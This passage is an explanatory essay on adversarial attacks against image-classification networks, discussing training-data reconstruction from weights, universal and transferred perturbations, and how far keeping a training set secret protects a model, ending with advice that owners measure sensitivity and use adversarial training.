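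Refael and colleagues show why a successful search may still return the wrong pictures. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient varies linearly with the image as long as the same units stay active. Two images with pixel values of 90 and 110, each with half the original λ, can then replace an image with a value of 100 without changing the sum. They prove that infinitely many false training sets can fit the weights equally well, some arbitrarily far from the real one. In their experiments, recovery also got worse when the attacker knew less about the range of the data.

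That result is only partly reassuring for photographs, because every attacker knows the range of pixel values and roughly what photographs look like. Still, an attacker who finds a plausible picture can't easily tell whether it was in the training set. An attacker making a universal perturbation doesn't need to know, because the data-free methods work without recovering any training images.

### What secrecy is still good for

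Owners have good reasons to keep training images secret. The insurer's documents contain information about customers' health, and an owner may have promised confidentiality to the people who supplied the images. A carefully labelled collection can also be worth a lot to a competitor.

Keeping the training set secret can also make an attack harder, particularly if the weights are private and no similar model is public. An attacker who had the training set could train a source network on the same images as the target, as in the transfer tests that succeeded. Without it, the attacker has to use a less similar source network and can't easily check whether the perturbation will work on the kind of images the owner uses.

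The strongest argument that secrecy offers protection is that most successful demonstrations relied on public data. In the usual transfer tests, the source and target networks were both trained on ImageNet, and the fine-tuned networks had also been trained on it first. The attack was much weaker in the X-ray test, where the data differed most. An owner who trains from scratch on unusual images and never releases the weights may therefore be considerably safer than the published fooling rates suggest.

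No one has measured how much safer a secret training set makes a network, and the owner controls only some of the conditions that protection depends on. Someone else may publish a model trained on similar pictures at any time. An owner who fine-tunes a public network gives up part of the advantage. An attacker can also use procedural noise, which requires neither images nor a model. Secrecy doesn't make the network any less sensitive to a perturbation that happens to work.

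The owner can measure that sensitivity with the real images and weights, which the attacker lacks. A useful test would take the owner's images and add procedural patterns and perturbations made with several public networks, including any network the owner's model was fine-tuned from. It would then compare the fooling rates with those for random noise of the same strength. If the rates are high, adversarial training is a better response than tighter control of the images, because it changes how the network reacts to the perturbation.
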